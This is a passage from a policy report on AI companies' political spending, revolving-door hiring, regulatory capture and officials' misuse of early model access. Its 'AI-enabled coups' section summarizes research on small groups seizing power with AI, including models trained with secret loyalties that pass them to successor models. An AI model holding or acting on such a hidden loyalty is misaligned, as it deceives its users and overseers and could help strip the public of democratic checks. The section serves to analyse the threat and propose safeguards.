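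Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the November midterms. Some of these groups don't disclose their donors. Others are super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

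Two networks of super PACs opposed each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is a major backer. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

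Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a June Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

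AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the whole election cycle. The most they spent on a general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

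An unpopular industry evidently can't count on buying elections, but its money may still affect the people who win them. A state legislator who watched a super PAC spend $8.1 million against a co-author of the RAISE Act may decide not to pursue AI legislation, and no spending tracker would record that decision. The cryptocurrency industry built a large fund to punish its opponents in the 2024 elections, and Leading the Future copied the method.

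Public First's $15 million for Bores shows that some donors support AI regulation, contrary to Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." But two groups of rich donors don't represent every view, and a rule that OpenAI and Anthropic both disliked might have no large donor behind it.

### Jobs, expertise and agendas

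Staff also move between government and the companies. In June, OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). In November, it hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll for a new role in national security (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials this year by early October, one of them to its board, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. Former Biden officials have made similar moves, which Beaty (2026) lists in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*.

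There is no public evidence that Ball or Driscoll favored OpenAI while in office. The concern is that an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to anger it, and that a former official knows whom to contact in government. Two of Wei's interviewees cited Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

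Officials depend on developers for knowledge even when nobody moves between government and industry. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts who work for companies with an interest in the answer. Such advice can be both honest and slanted. A former congressional staffer told Wei about a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer.

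Companies can also influence which solutions officials consider. In early 2024, some of Wei's interviewees worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation. Three states have since built their frontier laws around such documents, so the starting point became a company's own plan rather than a limit set by government. The former staffer suggested that a large company might like such a law because the company already does what the law requires, while its competitors have to catch up.

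### How officials could use secret rules

Suppose two banks apply for early access to a model like Mythos so they can patch their software, and officials choose the one whose chairman supports the president. The other bank's systems stay exposed for up to 30 days longer. That bank can't show that officials treated it unfairly, because it doesn't know the criteria.

The harm would be greater if the favored partner used the model to attack someone. A political party with early access could search for weaknesses in its opponent's computer systems as well as its own. The Center for American Progress also raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one his family had invested in, release its own.

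Unwritten rules also depend on who applies them. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated AI policy across the departments for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. A developer that had learned what she expected would have had to start again with her successor. Such turnover gives companies another reason to hire people who know the new officials.

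### AI-enabled coups

The most extreme abuse would be to seize power outright. In April 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organization Forethought published a study of how a small group could use AI to do this.

Anyone who seizes a country has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, and those people can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%.

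Wiblin (2025), in *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, interviewed Davidson about three routes to power:

- in a military coup, plotters subvert armed forces that rely on AI, for example by taking control of autonomous weapons
- a private group, perhaps the leaders of an AI company, builds armed forces of its own that AI controls
- an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances, for example by replacing officials who would refuse illegal orders

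A secret loyalty could help on any of these routes. Someone involved in training a model could make it secretly serve them, and the customer who later installed it in a ministry or a weapon might never find out. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to forbid their models to assist a coup, and to have several independent groups test whether the models follow this rule. Auditors would check the model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties. Developers would need security that stops even their own senior executives from making secret changes. They would also share new capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group had exclusive access to them. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, ban partisan use of official AI systems and make sure that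 nobody controlled enough of these systems to stage a coup.

No one has attempted such a coup. Armies still need people to maintain and supply their weapons, and a plotter's opponents would also have AI. But a group could do serious political damage long before AI can replace an army. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a model with strong hacking abilities lets a smaller group attack important digital infrastructure at a critical moment. It expects rival developers, and eventually open models, to match Mythos. That would end any one group's exclusive access, but it would also give many more people the means to disrupt an election. Sharing is therefore a safer remedy for exclusive access when the capability is mainly defensive.

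Developers could also set contractual limits on how governments use their AI, as Anthropic tried to do with the Defense Department. But those limits wouldn't help if a developer's own leaders were plotting to seize power.

### Which remedy addresses which failure?

The ratings in this table are judgments, since nobody has tested these remedies on frontier AI.

| Remedy | Against capture by developers | Against abuse by officials |
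|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Moderate: outsiders can spot a rule that suits one company | Strong: officials have to explain unequal treatment |
| Independent agency with fixed terms | Weak | Strong, if the president can't dismiss its leaders at will |
| Limits on staff movement | Moderate | Weak |
| Several suppliers | Moderate: government can afford to suspend one | Moderate: no single model runs everything |
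| Whistleblower channels | Moderate | Moderate, if complaints can go outside the executive branch |
| Legislative oversight | Weak while members depend on industry money | Strong when the president's opponents control a chamber |
| Public in-house expertise | Strong | Weak |

Making the regulator independent is the clearest example of a remedy for political abuse that can worsen industry capture. Leaders with fixed terms can resist a president who wants to punish a company or favor an ally. CAISSI's staff, who now reportedly answer informally to the White House, have no such protection. But an independent agency still needs information and political support, which the companies it regulates are eager to supply. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2023, industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI and employed 85% of the lobbyists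 working on AI in Washington.

Congress could reduce this drift by making the agency publish records of its meetings and by funding a public advocate to argue against the companies in its proceedings. The agency would also need a narrow mandate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that other groups besides developers would try to capture a central AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may want protection from AI that competes with them. An agency that could act only on catastrophic risks would have much less power to give them that protection.

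Limits on staff movement create a different conflict, between preventing capture and recruiting experts. Federal law already restricts senior officials from lobbying their former departments for a time, but they can still take jobs with companies that lobby those departments. A longer wait before taking such a job would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but it would also put off engineers whom the government badly needs. In a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that secondments, in which a company lends staff to a regulator, similarly build expertise but open a revolving door.

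Officials can also use conflict-of-interest concerns selectively. The testing center's director lost his job in April partly because he had worked for Anthropic, which the administration was fighting. A fixed rule that applied equally to former employees of every developer would make this harder. Wei and colleagues add that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict, so those offices need training too.

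Governments can best reduce their dependence on AI companies by building their own expertise, because an official who can test a model doesn't have to rely on its developer's claims. But testers need versions of the model without safeguards, and a government could use such a version to hack a critic. The testing team should therefore have no part in intelligence or police operations, and its computers should record every request in logs that an outside inspector can read.

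Using several suppliers makes it easier for a government to suspend any one of them, but it also makes one company's refusal a weaker check on the government, as the Defense Department's quick deal with OpenAI showed.

Whistleblower channels have fewer drawbacks, but the protections in California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws might not cover an engineer who learned that officials had demanded political favors in return for allowing a model's release. Congress could let developers' employees and civil servants report such demands to members of both parties on a committee, with a secure procedure for classified material. The committee would be a better recipient than an agency that had to investigate its own officials.

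Congress can also restrain the president directly. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to override it. Disclosure and access to the courts would help against both capture and abuse of power. An override is riskier, because a developer facing a justified order could spend heavily to persuade legislators to lift it. Oversight also depends on which party controls Congress. The president's party may not want to embarrass him, while his opponents may treat every dispute with a company as a scandal.

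To reduce the influence of money, Campaign Legal Center proposes stricter disclosure of political spending, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require overturning the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision or amending the Constitution. Disclosure is more realistic, but it also lets a vindictive president see which companies funded his opponents' campaigns, which is another reason to limit his discretion over their models.

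Published standards are the best place to start because they make both kinds of favoritism visible. But publishing a draft gives lobbyists specific wording to try to change, and companies can flood the agency with comments. Tests of dangerous abilities also have to stay partly secret. The government could still keep a register of early access to models that lists each partner, the date and the reason for choosing it. Leaders of both parties in Congress could see the register immediately, and the public could see it after the model's general release, with redactions for partners whose exposure would help an attacker. If one party's campaign got a model a month before the other's, the other party's leaders would know in time to object.
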